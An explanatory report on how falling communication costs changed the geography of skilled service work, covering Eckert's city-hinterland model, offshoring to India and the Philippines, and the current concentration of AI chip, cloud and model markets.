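In the 1990s, long-distance communication became so cheap that some writers expected location to stop mattering for office work. Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, made the best-known forecast in her 1997 book, *The Death of Distance*. In *Byte ride to everywhere*, a newspaper article about the book's argument, Cairncross predicted that any work done with a keyboard and screen could go anywhere in the world, limited mainly by time zones. An accountancy firm in Hampshire, in southern England, was already acting as the finance department of a Ukrainian wind turbine maker. Cairncross expected medicine, education and many professional services to follow, and poor countries to catch up as information reached them.

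Phone call prices had fallen sharply. In 1986 BT, the British telephone company, charged £3.30 for a three-minute call from London to New York. By the time Cairncross wrote the article, it charged 63 pence, and carrying the call cost less than an American cent a minute. Prices often fell more slowly than costs. Cairncross noted in *Telecommunications Survey* that a long-distance call cost little more to carry than a local one, yet prices had eased only slightly. Eckert (2019) writes in *Growing Apart* that optical fibre drove a steep fall in the price of sending data within the United States after 1975.

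Gaspar and Glaeser (1996), in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, had already questioned whether cheap communication would empty cities. It replaces some meetings, but it also lets people keep up with more contacts, some of whom they then want to meet. Suppose a consultant meets each of 10 clients six times a year, for a total of 60 meetings. If e-mail reduces this to four meetings per client but lets the consultant handle 20 clients, the total rises to 80, and an office near the clients becomes more valuable. Gaspar and Glaeser also argued that complicated ideas are hard to learn without a conversation. Their data suggested that telecommunications complement cities, or at least do little to replace them.

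The Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* (1997) reasoned that if communication technology could do what cities do without the traffic and high rents, firms and workers should be moving to the country. Crafts (2005), in *The 'Death of Distance'*, concluded that the technology had greatly increased international trade in services but had not made all locations equally attractive.

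### Eckert's city and hinterland

In 1991 Michael Byrd founded Bake Crafters, a frozen baked goods company, in Chattanooga, Tennessee. It later paid Salesforce, in San Francisco, to manage its customer relations and Xero, in Denver, to do its accounts, and in 2017 it opened a distribution centre in Lebanon, Pennsylvania. Its growth therefore raised demand for software engineers in San Francisco and Denver and for warehouse workers in Lebanon. Eckert studies how much of this geographic separation of work was caused by cheaper communication, and how cheaper communication affected the college wage premium, the extra pay of workers with some college education.

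The simplest version of the model has a city and a hinterland. High-skill workers produce business services, such as law, accounting and software, and are more productive in the city. Low-skill workers make goods, using business services as an input. Trade in goods between the two places is free, but trade in services has an iceberg cost τ. Workers do not move.

When τ is high, each region produces its own services. The city's better lawyers charge less for each piece of advice, so local goods makers share the benefit and the wage premium is the same in both regions. When τ is low enough, the city sells services to the hinterland. Its high-skill workers no longer depend on local customers, and their pay rises. High-skill workers in the hinterland face new competition.

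Suppose the city is 1.5 times as productive in services, services make up 40 percent of the cost of goods, and each region has one high-skill worker for every two low-skill ones. Eckert's equations then give these premiums:

| Delivery cost τ | Premium in the city | Premium in the hinterland |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 or more | 33% | 33% |
| 1.1 | 49% | 17% |
| 1 | 60% | 7% |

In Krugman's model, the core's advantage shrinks to nothing as delivery becomes free. In Eckert's model, the regions keep growing apart until delivery is free (τ = 1), because the city is better at producing services whatever the delivery cost, and cheaper delivery lets it sell to more people. The model takes this advantage as given, so it can't explain why the city is better at services or predict whether it will stay better.

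### How to measure trade that nobody records

American statistics track shipments of goods between cities but not sales of services such as legal advice, so Eckert inferred those sales. If a town's firms and households use $100 million of business services a year and its own service firms sell $60 million, the town must buy at least $40 million from elsewhere.

Eckert estimated these surpluses and deficits for 741 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties linked by commuting. The estimates used census wage data for each zone's production and national tables of what industries buy from one another for its use. Production became more unequal across zones relative to use, so more services must have moved between zones. On one measure, the gap between high and low zones was 1.25 times as wide for production as for use in 1980, and 1.65 times as wide in 2010.

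A surplus is only the difference between what a zone sells and what it buys. To get total trade, Eckert assumed that a zone with a surplus buys no services from other American zones, then calculated how strongly distance must discourage trade to produce those totals. Doubling the distance between two zones cut trade in services by about 77 percent in 1980 and 65 percent in 2010. The effect of distance on trade in goods did not change.

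On this basis, delivering a business service to another zone became about 60 percent cheaper on average between 1980 and 2010, and 75 percent cheaper over 1,000 miles. These figures depend on σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers in different regions. Eckert used σ = 4 for this calculation and σ = 5 in the rest of the study. At σ = 5, the fall over 1,000 miles would be about 65 percent. Delivery costs here include anything that makes a buyer prefer a local supplier, such as phone bills, travel time or a lack of trust.

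Canada does record trade in services between its provinces, so Eckert could check the method there. Eckert predicted the trade between each pair of provinces in 2000 from how much each province produced and used, and from the size of total trade relative to surpluses and deficits. The predictions explained 83 percent of the variation in actual trade. Delivery costs between provinces fell by about 25 percent from 1999 to 2015, a slower fall than in the American estimate. Two-way trade between provinces also grew. If it grew in the United States too, Eckert's assumption of one-way trade understates the fall in delivery costs there.

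### What one changed number can explain

Eckert then built a larger model of all 741 zones, in which workers choose where to live and what work to do, and fitted it to the economy of 1980. The experiment changed the effect of distance on trade in services from its 1980 value to its 2010 value and kept everything else, including technology and workers' education, as it was in 1980.

The college wage premium actually grew fastest in places that already specialised in business services, and the experiment reproduced about half of that relationship. It raised the national premium by 10.0 percent, compared with an actual rise of 27.6 percent, so Eckert attributes more than 30 percent of the national rise to cheaper communication.

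Much of the national effect depends on buildings being scarce. When Eckert left buildings and other capital out of the model, the premium rose by only 4.3 percent. Skilled workers who move to service cities push up rents, so employers have to pay more to attract others, and some of the extra pay goes to landlords. In the model, low-skill workers did best in places that made goods, because their employers could buy cheaper services, and hardly anyone's real wages grew in medium-sized places with no clear speciality.

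An experiment like this can show that a factor is large enough to matter if the model's assumptions roughly hold, but not that it caused the trend, because the economy changed between 1980 and 2010 in many ways that the model leaves out. Eckert accepts that services would also have become more concentrated if the leading cities had become better at producing them while communication costs stayed the same. Each experiment starts from 1980 and changes one thing, so two experiments can explain the same part of the trend, and a factor that explains half of it doesn't limit other factors to the remaining half.

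### Cheaper messages or cheaper computers?

Eckert's later work shows how easily the explanation can change. The August 2019 version of *Skilled Tradable Services*, by Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh (2019), studied American industries that employ many graduates and can serve distant customers, such as finance, information and professional services, and credited cheaper communication. An expert's knowledge can help any number of people, but the cost of sharing it limits how many. As that cost falls, the best experts can specialise in the hardest problems from all over the country, and small differences in ability become large differences in pay. Clement (2019), in *Superstars in the age of information*, notes that Alfred Marshall saw something similar in the 1890s, when leading businessmen used the telegraph to run larger companies over wider areas.

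The November 2020 version, retitled *Skilled Scalable Services* (Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh, 2020), gives a different cause, cheaper computing equipment. Firms in the model can pay a fixed cost to lower the cost of each unit, like the restaurant chain that buys scheduling software. This pays off first for the most productive firms, which in these industries are mostly in large cities. As equipment gets cheaper, other firms buy it too, but the more productive firms also buy more.

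Between 1980 and 2015, the gap in average pay between New York, the densest American city, and Orlando, which is about average in density, grew by 32 percentage points. Four industries (information, finance and insurance, professional services, and company management) account for all of the faster wage growth in dense cities, although they employ only about a fifth of workers. A model fitted to 1980 reproduced most of this growth when given the actual fall in equipment prices.

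So cheaper delivery reproduced about half of one regional pattern, and cheaper computers reproduced most of a closely related one. Both explanations could be right, because a firm that buys a better computer system may use it to serve clients further away. But if delivery cost was the main barrier, AI can remove only the small cost that remains for large customers. If the main cause was instead equipment that benefits large, productive firms most, AI could widen the gaps further, because it also has a large fixed cost.

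### Managers in one city, production in another

Cheaper communication may also have led individual firms to split their work across locations, as in Duranton and Puga's account of head offices and factories. Jiao and Tian (2024), in *Geographic Fragmentation in a Knowledge Economy*, model teams whose manager and production workers may live in different cities. Large cities are better for managers and small ones are cheaper for production, so better internet should draw skilled workers to large cities and production workers to small ones.

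American data fit this prediction. Between 1980 and 2013, the share of workers in high-paid occupations rose by about 4 percentage points in the largest city and by less than 1 point in the smallest places. Better internet was associated with a higher share of skilled workers in large cities and a lower share in small cities.

Places that were attracting skilled workers anyway might also have attracted better internet. Jiao and Tian therefore predicted each place's internet speed from its elevation and from the share of homes that had a telephone before 1980. Low ground floods more often and has hotter summers, which makes cable networks more expensive to build and maintain. They found the same pattern using only the predicted speeds. Later internet quality was also unrelated to changes in the skilled share between 1950 and 1980. Elevation seems a better choice than telephone ownership, which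 probably also reflects how prosperous a place was.

It is much less certain how large a city must be before better internet raises its skilled share. The threshold is several times higher when estimated with predicted speeds than in the simple comparison. In Jiao and Tian's counterfactual, the shift of skilled workers towards large cities would have been 60 percent smaller without the internet. Better internet also raised real incomes by 3.6 percent for production workers and 3.4 percent for managers. The gains are similar because both groups can move.

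Glaeser and Ponzetto (2010), in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, use a similar idea to explain why some old industrial cities recovered and others did not. Cheaper communication lets factories leave expensive cities, which lowers incomes and property values there. Cheaper communication also makes new ideas worth more, because inventors can have them produced cheaply elsewhere. Cities where people come up with new products or new kinds of finance gain from this effect. In the model, land prices in such a city fall while the factories are leaving and rise once they have gone.

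In 1977, pay per worker was slightly higher in Wayne County, which contains Detroit, than in Manhattan. By 2002 it was less than 60 percent of Manhattan's. In 1977, manufacturing accounted for 55 percent of all pay in Wayne County and 20 percent in Manhattan. By 2002 it was still Wayne County's largest sector, but its share had fallen to 20 percent, while finance and professional services made up 54 percent of pay in Manhattan.

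Across 85 metropolitan areas, income grew by about 5 percent more between 1980 and 2000 for each extra percentage point of workers in highly educated occupations in 1980, or nearly 4 percent after Glaeser and Ponzetto allowed for the share of graduates in the population. Population growth had no such link nationally. It did in the Northeast and Midwest, but the link disappeared when they allowed for graduates. Glaeser and Ponzetto call the evidence suggestive. They did not measure communication costs, so their comparisons don't show that cheaper communication was the reason skilled cities did better. Detroit depended so heavily on one industry that it might have declined even without cheaper communication.

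### Who gained when networks spread

Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein studied businesses' use of advanced internet technology and local wages in the United States from 1995 to 2000. Wages rose with internet use in only about 6 percent of counties, which were already populous, educated and rich and had many firms that used information technology heavily. Elsewhere the two were unrelated. The internet accounted for over half of the difference in wage growth between the well-off counties and the rest, though firms in the well-off counties may have bought more technology because their business was already growing.

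In the 1980s, American universities joined Bitnet, an early computer network that carried e-mail and files. Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb studied papers in engineering journals and found that universities collaborated more after they connected. Those in the middle of the rankings gained most, largely by working with top universities. The effect was strongest for universities near one another, which fits Gaspar and Glaeser's argument that electronic contact and face-to-face meetings can complement each other.

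The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Researchers at a mid-ranked university can publish more with those at a famous one without earning more. Fast internet doesn't help a county sell to distant customers if it has nothing they want to buy. Bitnet also gave mid-ranked researchers access to colleagues and equipment, whereas a fast connection may mainly have exposed local firms to new competitors.

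In Eckert's model, AI could change both the delivery cost τ and the city's productivity lead. Selling an AI model's answers everywhere lowers τ, which favours the city. Giving hinterland accountants the same AI model may narrow the city's lead, much as an AI assistant helped novice customer-support agents most. Suppose the lead in the earlier example falls from 1.5 to 1.1. With free delivery, the premium would be 40 percent in the city and 27 percent in the hinterland, instead of 60 and 7.

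### Why studies of urban concentration disagree

Part of the disagreement over whether distance came to matter less arises because some studies measure pay and others count jobs. In the August 2019 paper, Eckert and colleagues found that wages in skilled services grew fastest in the densest areas, which could suggest that distance mattered more. But these areas did not increase their share of the country's jobs in those services, which could suggest that it mattered less. Among Yale's 2017 graduates, 54 percent moved to five cities that had 14 percent of American jobs. This is consistent with the job finding because Yale graduates are a tiny and unusual group, and expensive cities can attract them while losing other workers in the same industries.

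The results also depend on which industries a study counts. Eckert's 2019 study of 741 zones, which did find that jobs in business services were becoming more concentrated, includes property and office support work such as call centres. Eckert's work with Ganapati and Walsh leaves out office support, and its 2020 version also leaves out property. Eckert also sorted occupations by whether people could do them from a distance. Among workers whose jobs need abstract thinking, pay grew faster for those who can serve distant clients, such as lawyers and managers, than for those who can't, such as dentists and teachers. The difference was largest in cities that already specialised in services. Among other workers the difference was small, perhaps because Eckert classed bartenders as able to work remotely.

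The studies are also hard to compare because they use different geographic units. Glaeser and Ponzetto measured pay per worker in the largest county of each metropolitan area. For Boston this is Middlesex County, which contains Cambridge but not the city of Boston. The other studies mostly use commuting zones. A law firm that moves from Manhattan to Brooklyn changes counties but stays in the same commuting zone, so the move counts as dispersal only in county data.

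Nearly all of the widening of the family income gap between metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2000 took place in the 1980s, according to Glaeser and Ponzetto. Most businesses weren't online yet, so the internet can't have caused that part, although cheaper calls, fax machines and office computers could have. Eckert estimates that half of the 30-year decline in the effect of distance on services also came before 1990.

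## What did offshoring show about services that can be bought from anywhere?

Eckert's figures cover trade within the United States. From the 1990s, American and European companies also began to buy office work from countries with much lower wages, above all India and the Philippines. Economists call this offshoring. It shows what buyers did when they could get such work from distant countries, years before AI could do any of it.

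### Which services can cross a distance

A tradable service is one that a supplier can sell outside its own region. Official statistics give little detail on which services these are. The United States publishes trade figures for more than 10,000 categories of goods but only about 30 of services.

Gervais and Jensen (2013), in *The Tradability of Services*, got around this with a method like Eckert's. They studied 969 American industries, 506 of them services, including shops and transport. For each industry, they compared what firms in each of 183 regions sold in 2007 with what buyers in that region bought, which gives the minimum share of sales that went to other regions.

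By this measure, electronic auction firms made at least 82 percent of their sales to other regions, and dentists only 6 percent. An industry may also cluster because some regions produce more cheaply, so Gervais and Jensen allowed for differences in wages and productivity. They then calculated how costly trade over distance must be to produce the pattern they saw.

| Sector | Minimum share sold to other regions, average | Cost of distance, average (index) | Tradable part of the sector's output |
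|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 59% | 0.8 | 73% |
| Finance and insurance | 44% | 5.7 | 21% |
| Information | 43% | 7.8 | 24% |
| Professional services | 32% | 4.9 | 13% |
| Education and health care | 23% | 3.1 | 6% |
| Retail | 21% | 6.0 | 1% |

The last column depends on the cutoff for counting an industry as tradable. Gervais and Jensen set it at an index of 1.45, which makes about three quarters of manufacturing tradable. No service sector meets the cutoff on average, but many individual service industries do. Together, these industries produce almost as much as tradable manufacturing and pay nearly 30 percent more than other service industries.

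The method treats a service as tradable if its producers cluster geographically, which can give wrong results. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, pointed out that an earlier study of occupations, which also relied on clustering, rated lawyers and judges 96 percent tradable and data entry clerks 7 percent. Data entry is very easy to offshore, but in 2000 offices all over the country probably still employed their own clerks.

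### Blinder's estimate

In 2006, Blinder made a rough guess that 42 to 56 million American jobs could move abroad, 28 to 42 million of them in services. *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2009) replaced that guess with a count based on 817 occupations, each judged by what the work involves.

To count offshorable jobs, Blinder first asked whether the worker has to be at a particular place in the United States, as a child care worker does. If not, he asked whether the worker has to be near colleagues. Proofreaders do not, so he classed their job as highly offshorable. Factory workers do, but the whole factory could move, so he classed their job as offshorable. He then scored each occupation from 0 to 100, with computer programmers at 100, bookkeepers at 84 and accountants at 72.

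Depending on the cutoff, 22.2, 25.6 or 29.0 percent of jobs in 2004 (28.9 to 37.8 million) were potentially offshorable, including almost all factory jobs. Jobs' offshorability scores had almost no relation to pay or education.

Blinder's offshorability scores are personal judgements. When 901 business students at Harvard repeated the exercise, their scores had a 0.60 correlation with his, and they put the share of offshorable jobs at between 21 and 42 percent. Blinder also insisted that only a fraction of these jobs would actually leave. The research firm Forrester forecast actual losses of about 3.4 million service jobs by 2015.

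### What happened to those jobs

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), Adam Ozimek, then chief economist of the freelance marketplace Upwork, matched 414 occupations to census figures. He found no relationship between how offshorable a job was rated in 2007 and how fast it grew over the next decade.

According to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 highly offshorable occupations grew and 11 shrank, and together they lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. The next group, which Blinder had called simply "offshorable", gained more than 1.5 million.

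The share of Americans working at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations that Blinder had scored highest. Blinder had correctly identified the jobs that people could do from a distance, but employers mostly gave those jobs to people in the same country.

Ozimek's result is good evidence against mass job losses up to 2017, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. An occupation can grow at home while some of its work moves abroad, if demand grows fast enough for both. Ozimek counted jobs, not pay. Blinder had found that the 5.7 million workers in the most offshorable occupations already earned about 14 percent less in 2004 than others with similar education, perhaps because employers could threaten to replace them. Ozimek's data also end before most of the growth in India's software exports, which rose from $77 billion in the year to March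 2018 to $204 billion in the year to March 2026.

### Why so much work stayed at home

Wages abroad were low, but working with a distant supplier took extra effort. Suppose an American programmer costs $100 an hour, an Indian one costs $40, and a job takes either of them 100 hours. Moving the job to India appears to save $6,000. If an American manager at $100 an hour then spends 40 extra hours explaining the job and sorting out misunderstandings, the saving shrinks to $2,000. The extra management doubles the cost of the Indian work from $4,000 to $8,000, so τ is 2 even though delivery over the internet is free.

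Much of what the manager has to explain is tacit knowledge, which people in a company pick up without writing it down. A colleague who works from home in Ohio already has much of it and keeps roughly the same hours. When it is 9 a.m. in New York, it is evening in Bengaluru and later still in Manila. The time difference suits a programmer who fixes faults while American offices are closed, but call-centre staff in Manila must work at night to answer American customers.

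Licensing rules tie other work to a place. A lawyer in India can research American cases but generally can't sign the court filing, and an American hospital usually needs a radiologist licensed in its state to give the final reading of a scan. Blinder mentions research that called the offshoring of radiology an urban myth.

Trust matters even when these obstacles are small. On Upwork, clients can see how earlier customers rated a freelancer, and the company holds the payment until the work is done. American clients could hire from anywhere in the world, yet they hired more Americans than people of any other nationality. Ozimek attributes this partly to shared language and culture. Clients outside the United States hired about as many Americans as Indians, so quality must often have mattered more than price. Upwork profits from remote work, so it has an interest in good news about it. Ozimek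 did not measure how much each obstacle contributed.

AI avoids some of these obstacles. A model is available at any hour and works in dozens of languages, and a company can give it thousands of pages of background in seconds. But it can't hold a licence, and clients may trust it less than they trust a person. The barriers that protected American office workers from Indian competitors may therefore protect them less well from AI. The price gap is also far larger. The Indian programmer in the example charges 40 percent of the American rate, while the AI contract review cost less than a thousandth as much as the lawyer's.

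### What moved to India and the Philippines

Offshoring was still large enough to create two major export industries. According to the latest annual survey of software exporters by India's central bank, reported in IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026), the United States bought 54.1 percent of the exports and Europe 31.8 percent. Exporters delivered 91.7 percent of the work without going to the client's premises.

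The Philippines specialised in answering telephones. Its industry employed 1.8 million people in 2024, according to AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies. They made up 3.8 percent of the workforce but brought in revenue equal to 8.2 percent of GDP.

Work therefore spread from rich countries to poorer ones, as in Krugman and Venables' model, where low wages draw firms out of the core once delivery is cheap. The spread was uneven. Both countries have large numbers of educated English speakers, and Blinder expected English-speaking countries to send more work abroad than others. The two industries now employ about 7.8 million people, many of whom serve Europe or the Indian market. Even with those workers included, the total is just over a quarter of the 28 million jobs at the low end of Blinder's 2006 guess of how many US service jobs could move abroad.

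Within each country the work gathered in a few places. India's industry grew mainly in Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Chennai, Pune, Mumbai and the area around Delhi, and the Philippines' in Manila and Cebu. A call centre that needs 2,000 people who speak good English can find them much faster in a big city, and workers prefer a place with several employers. Marshall's shared pool of skilled labour drew employers together even though their customers were thousands of miles away.

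The Philippines has tried to spread the jobs out. Gita-Carlos (2023) reported on a plan for a million new jobs by 2028, at least 550,000 of them in the countryside. The industry has since lowered its overall target and now expects to add between 350,000 and 640,000 jobs over that period. Even at the top of that range, nearly all of the new jobs would have to be in the countryside to meet the original goal for rural jobs.

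### Who owned the work

Concentration among suppliers in India rose and then fell. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) compares the sales of the ten largest listed IT companies with the country's software exports.

| Year to March | India's software exports | Sales of the ten largest IT companies, as a share of exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $23.6 billion | 45.5% |
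| 2018 | $77.3 billion | 71.9% |
| 2026 | $203.7 billion | 45.8% |

The shares are approximate, because some of the companies' sales are in India. In the latest year exports grew 12.8 percent, while the ten companies grew only 3.6 percent. A likely reason is that multinationals have opened their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, and moved work there that they used to buy from companies such as Infosys.

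If an American bank employs 5,000 programmers in Hyderabad directly instead of contracting with Infosys, the jobs stay in India at Indian wages. But ownership of the operation moves back to the United States, and the bank keeps the profit that Infosys would have made.

### Has AI reduced outsourced work?

Employment was still rising in both India and the Philippines in the latest annual figures. The Indian numbers below are estimates that Nasscom, the industry's trade body, made shortly before the year ended, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. The Philippine numbers come from the country's industry association, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) and Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

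| | India, year to March 2026 | Philippines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $315 billion | $40 billion |
| Workers | 5.95 million | 1.9 million |
| Growth in revenue | 6.1% | about 6% |
| Growth in workers | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Revenue per worker | $53,000 | $21,000 |

In both countries revenue grew faster than the workforce. That could be an early effect of AI, but higher prices and a shift towards better-paid work would produce the same pattern. In the Straits Times article, the economist JC Punongbayan adds that total employment can rise while AI removes some jobs, and that it might have risen faster without AI.

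Studies that look directly for AI's effect on employment have found little so far, except among young workers. Punongbayan cites a June 2026 review by the International Labour Organization, which concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited, and a Yale study that found no clear link between AI use and changes in American employment. A Stanford study of American payrolls found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had lagged behind their peers', mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The researchers do not claim that AI caused this.

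India may be seeing something similar. Nasscom's president said hiring from universities had "come down significantly". If companies stop recruiting beginners, total employment can keep growing for a while and then stall, because few people are being trained to replace those who leave.

Investors reacted much more strongly than employers. In February 2026 a sell-off took about $44 billion off the value of Indian IT shares, partly over fears that AI would disrupt the industry. Share prices reflect expected profits, not current jobs. They can also fall because clients are moving work to their own Indian offices, which takes business from the listed companies but keeps the wages in India.

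Industry forecasts also deserve caution, whether they predict growth or decline. That same month Nasscom expected India's technology exports to grow 5.6 percent, to $246 billion, according to Business Standard's *IT services to cross $300 bn milestone in revenue for FY26*. Exports grew 13 percent, to $264.4 billion. In November, Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026) reported a Nasscom warning that AI could shrink the markets for software maintenance and call centres, which is a prediction rather than a measured loss.

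In 2022 the Philippine association aimed for $59 billion of revenue and 2.5 million workers by 2028. In 2026, the Inquirer reported, it cut these targets to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion and between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers. Punongbayan thinks the old targets were too ambitious, since meeting them would have required employment to grow 9.6 percent a year. The industry also faces a political threat from the United States, where a bill in Congress and proposals from the communications regulator would discourage companies from sending calls abroad. Clients may hold back before any rule takes effect.

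### Wages abroad or payments to AI owners

When an American company moves work to Manila, most of the money it pays there becomes income for people in the Philippines. If a bank pays a Manila call centre $12 for an hour of calls and the agent gets $4, much of the rest goes to supervisors, the landlord, the electricity company and the centre's owners. They all spend part of this income nearby, which supports shops and builders. This is the home market effect from Krugman's model, and it helped Manila and Bengaluru grow.

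Now suppose an AI service can take the same calls for $2. The bank saves $10, and the $2 goes to the owners of the model, the chips and the data centre. The Philippines gets nothing from those calls unless it hosts the computing or its residents own shares in these companies. If the AI company has no serious rivals, it might charge $10 and receive most of what the bank would otherwise have saved. Competition between AI suppliers determines how the bank and the AI company split the gain, but it does not restore the income lost in Manila.

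Companies may switch only some of their calls to AI. If people still handle the quarter of calls that involve angry customers or unusual problems, $3 of the original $12 still goes to Manila. Those agents may earn more per hour because their work would be harder. The effect on Manila depends largely on whether AI makes Filipino agents so much cheaper per call that companies order many more calls.

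Offshoring also had a limit that benefited workers, because each extra hour of work took an hour of somebody's time and employers had to compete for staff as the industry grew. Blinder mentions reports from the 2000s that Indian IT companies were short of skilled workers and that wages were rising. An AI company that wins more customers runs more copies of its model, and it may run short of chips. In 2026 that shortage raised the rental price of chips, so the extra income went to the chips' owners.

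In the industry association's lower scenario for the Philippines, revenue rises by about $3 billion between 2025 and 2028, to $43.3 billion, while employment falls by about 40,000. Revenue per worker grows by about 10 percent, but call centres would have to pay for their AI out of that revenue. If their AI bill grew by more than $3 billion, the industry would have less left for wages than in 2025, despite record revenue.

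## How concentrated is the supply of AI now, and where is it?

Chip makers design the processors that AI runs on, cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them out, developers train the models, and software firms build the models into applications such as coding tools. A few American companies lead at each of these stages, but estimates of their lead vary with how each source defines the market.

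### Does Nvidia have 60 percent of AI chips or 90?

Nvidia supplies about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, puts its share of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, at about 90 percent. Both figures can be right if the second leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. For example, if Nvidia's chips provided 60 units of computing power, other chip makers sold 7 and cloud companies made 33 for themselves, Nvidia would supply 60 percent of all AI computing power but about 90 percent of the computing power that chip makers sell.

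For universities and start-ups that can't design their own chips, Nvidia's market share is closer to 90 percent. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks which chips researchers name in openly published work and projects that Nvidia will account for about 91 percent of the 2026 total. According to 财联社, Nvidia's best chips sell for about $30,000 each and its margin is 75 percent, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to make.

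Nvidia's margins attract rivals. AMD, the second-largest maker of such chips, more than doubled its data-centre revenue in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. About 150 start-ups are developing AI chips, and Google and Amazon have begun selling theirs to other companies. China may become a separate market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese makers, above all Huawei and Cambricon, to push out Nvidia and AMD there. Nvidia's share of the world market would then fall, but buyers inside and outside China would still depend on one or two suppliers.

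### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The buyers of chips are concentrated too. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts their operations per second into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a common chip in 2023 and 2024. The total leaves out chips from smaller makers, so 71 percent is probably slightly too high. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most capacity, largely in chips of its own design.

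The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and DeepMind's could be anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world, so more than half of the world's AI computing went to other uses, such as recommending videos or serving other companies' customers.

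OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from competitors, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell AI models. Renting also lets them choose among suppliers. SpaceX, which built its data centres for its own models, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

The cloud services market as a whole is less concentrated than the ownership of AI chips. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026) reports figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon received 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 0.14, the same as for seven firms of equal size. But this spending includes ordinary storage, databases and web hosting, so the figures are weak evidence of who controls the scarce AI chips.

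The three leaders' combined share of the cloud market rose from 61 to 63 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In 2026 it fell back to 61 percent. Total spending had grown 55 percent in a year, and part of the increase went to newcomers. SpaceX now has 3 percent of the market, and Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have 2 percent each. Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

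### The market for models

Business spending is more concentrated among model providers than among cloud providers. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates what companies spend on model APIs, which let their own software use a model. Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these shares rose from about 0.28 to 0.41, equivalent to about two and a half firms of equal size.

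Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic, so it has an interest in these figures. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that the survey behind the figures reached nearly 400 decision-makers in September, all at American companies. The survey could easily miss how companies in Europe or Asia buy AI.

Two other surveys define the market differently. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, counts how many of the company's business customers pay each supplier (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The news site VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly use to coordinate AI agents and reports the answers of the 162 that named one (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

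| What the survey measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on model APIs (Menlo Ventures, September) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of Ramp's customers that pay the supplier (Kharazian, October) | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
| Share of companies that use it as their main agent platform (Marshall, August) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Anthropic is far ahead on spending, slightly ahead on customers and well behind as an agent platform. A software company that pays Anthropic $2 million a year has a large effect on Menlo's figures, which measure spending, but counts the same as a café with one subscription in Ramp's, which count customers. Marshall's figures don't include spending. Neither Menlo's nor Ramp's figures describe a typical business, because Menlo's give more weight to large spenders and Ramp's customers include many young technology companies.

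### Applications

Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $77.3 billion a year on AI applications, including $34 billion on coding tools and $25 billion on chatbots and office assistants. Two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take in $24 billion between them, or 70 percent of spending on coding tools. A year earlier they earned about $1 billion, roughly a quarter of a much smaller market.

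Model developers have made less progress in other applications. Established software companies and other incumbents receive 91 percent of spending on AI for IT departments, 88 percent for data science and 68 percent for human resources. They already hold their customers' records, and a hiring tool is harder to check automatically than a piece of code. But many of these companies pay a model developer for every request, so some of their revenue goes to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Menlo estimates that those three received 69 percent of what businesses spent on using AI in 2026, up from 50 percent in 2025.

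### 1,246 AI companies in 32 economies

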